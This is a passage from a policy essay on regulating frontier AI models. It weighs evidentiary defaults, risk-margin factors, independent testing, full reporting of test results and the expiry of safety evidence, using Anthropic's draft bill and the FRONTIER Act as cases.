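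Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on the process they follow. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone rules on what developers may do, though not necessarily a decisive one. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents give governments better evidence. They list 15 such measures. A margin that can keep a model off the market is a rule on what developers may do, so their argument doesn't show that governments should impose one now, but it does support collecting the data that would make one workable.

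They also explain why developers may not collect those data unprompted. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent can use the documents in court. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a design flaw may be creating evidence against the company. A margin gives the company a reason to document its findings, but only the favourable ones, so it would work best alongside a duty to document them all.

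Casper and colleagues argue that calls for more evidence before regulating have a bad history, and they compare some of them to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They criticise a 2024 article that wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted highly committal policies. Several of its writers, including Rishi Bommasani, later worked on the California report, which is more supportive of acting before harm occurs. Bommasani and colleagues count simulations and reasoning from theory as evidence, and point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

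The report summed up its approach as "trust but verify" and took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their models, that third parties check their claims, and that governments collect reports of harm. A regulator would need all of this to run a margin. But none of the report's eight principles settles, as a default does, who should lose when the evidence is still insufficient after developers have published and third parties have checked.

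A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would settle this question in the developer's favour. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model. The model in the example would go on sale, since even a risk of 3 in 10,000 a year is hardly imminent. A lack of data would protect its developer much as it protected chemical manufacturers under the original TSCA.

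The journalist Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. Still, the draft would require the government to prove a danger, even though Anthropic had earlier added safeguards to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule one out.

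A good reason to make the government prove its case is that a power to stop a product without evidence is easy to abuse, for instance against a company that has displeased the president. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this danger without making the government wait for a court. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

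As their sponsors and critics describe them, neither bill starts from a number that evidence can reduce. Anthropic's draft relies on a court's judgement, and the FRONTIER Act relies on the judgement of verifiers and officials. A margin could fit fairly easily into the FRONTIER Act's system, because a verifier deciding whether a developer's practices are adequate could start with a default factor and ask for evidence before using a smaller one.

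### Who tests, and which results count

If developers choose their own testers, the testers have a reason to please them. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their testers as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. But a tester that wants next year's contract may still test this year's model leniently. Stanciuc reports that Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, worries that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A regulator could avoid this by collecting a fee from the developer and assigning the testers itself.

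The developer should also have to report every test. If each testing team has a 20% chance of missing a model's weakness, a developer that hires five teams has a 67% chance of getting at least one report that misses it, and could submit only that report. If the developer must submit all five, the chance that none mentions the weakness is 0.03%.

As with chemicals, a developer may prefer not to test if a bad result could raise its factor above 10. The regulator can deal with this problem by requiring a basic set of tests for every model and making only additional studies, registered in advance, optional.

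### How far the factor can fall, and for how long

A floor would stop developers from arguing the factor down to 1, just as the output floor limits how far banks' models can reduce their capital. It has to be low enough that developers still gain from producing evidence. In the example, any floor above 3.33 would keep the model from a general release however good the evidence was, and the developer would have no reason to pay for both studies. A floor of 2 would allow the combined factor of 2.7. Separate floors could reflect how easily outsiders can check each kind of evidence, but a floor on one factor can keep the total too high. If the factor for missed capability could not fall below 2, the total would be 3.6 and the yearly risk 1.08 in 10,000, just over the limit.

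Evidence about a model also goes out of date, because developers keep training their models, connect them to new tools and let them work with other models. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on another company's model, which that company can update without notice. They recommend keeping the safety argument up to date through continuous evaluation.

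Under current rules, developers largely decide when old evidence no longer counts. Kwon and Casper point out that the EU's Code requires a new assessment when a developer has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have materially undermined the previous one. California and New York also let large developers set their own criteria. A company can honestly judge each of many small changes to be trivial. If a model's success rate on dangerous tasks rises by 1% a day, it barely changes from one day to the next, but after 60 days it is 82% higher, which is more than a capability factor of 1.5 would cover. A regulator should therefore compare the current model with the last version that outsiders tested, and should itself specify how much extra training or which new tools require another test.

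The two parts of the factor should expire for different reasons. Evidence about capability becomes outdated when the developer changes the model or what it can connect to. Evidence about safeguards can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attackers find new methods, so it also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months after the test.

When evidence expires, the factor it supported should return to its default. If the capability factor in the example returned to 3.16 while the safeguard factor stayed at 1.8, the yearly risk would rise to 1.71 in 10,000, and the developer would have to restrict the model again until it had new results. This gives the developer a good reason to test before a major update, but also a reason to delay small updates, including ones that fix a safety problem. The regulator could let a developer install such a fix immediately and keep the reduced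 factor for a month while testers examine the new version.
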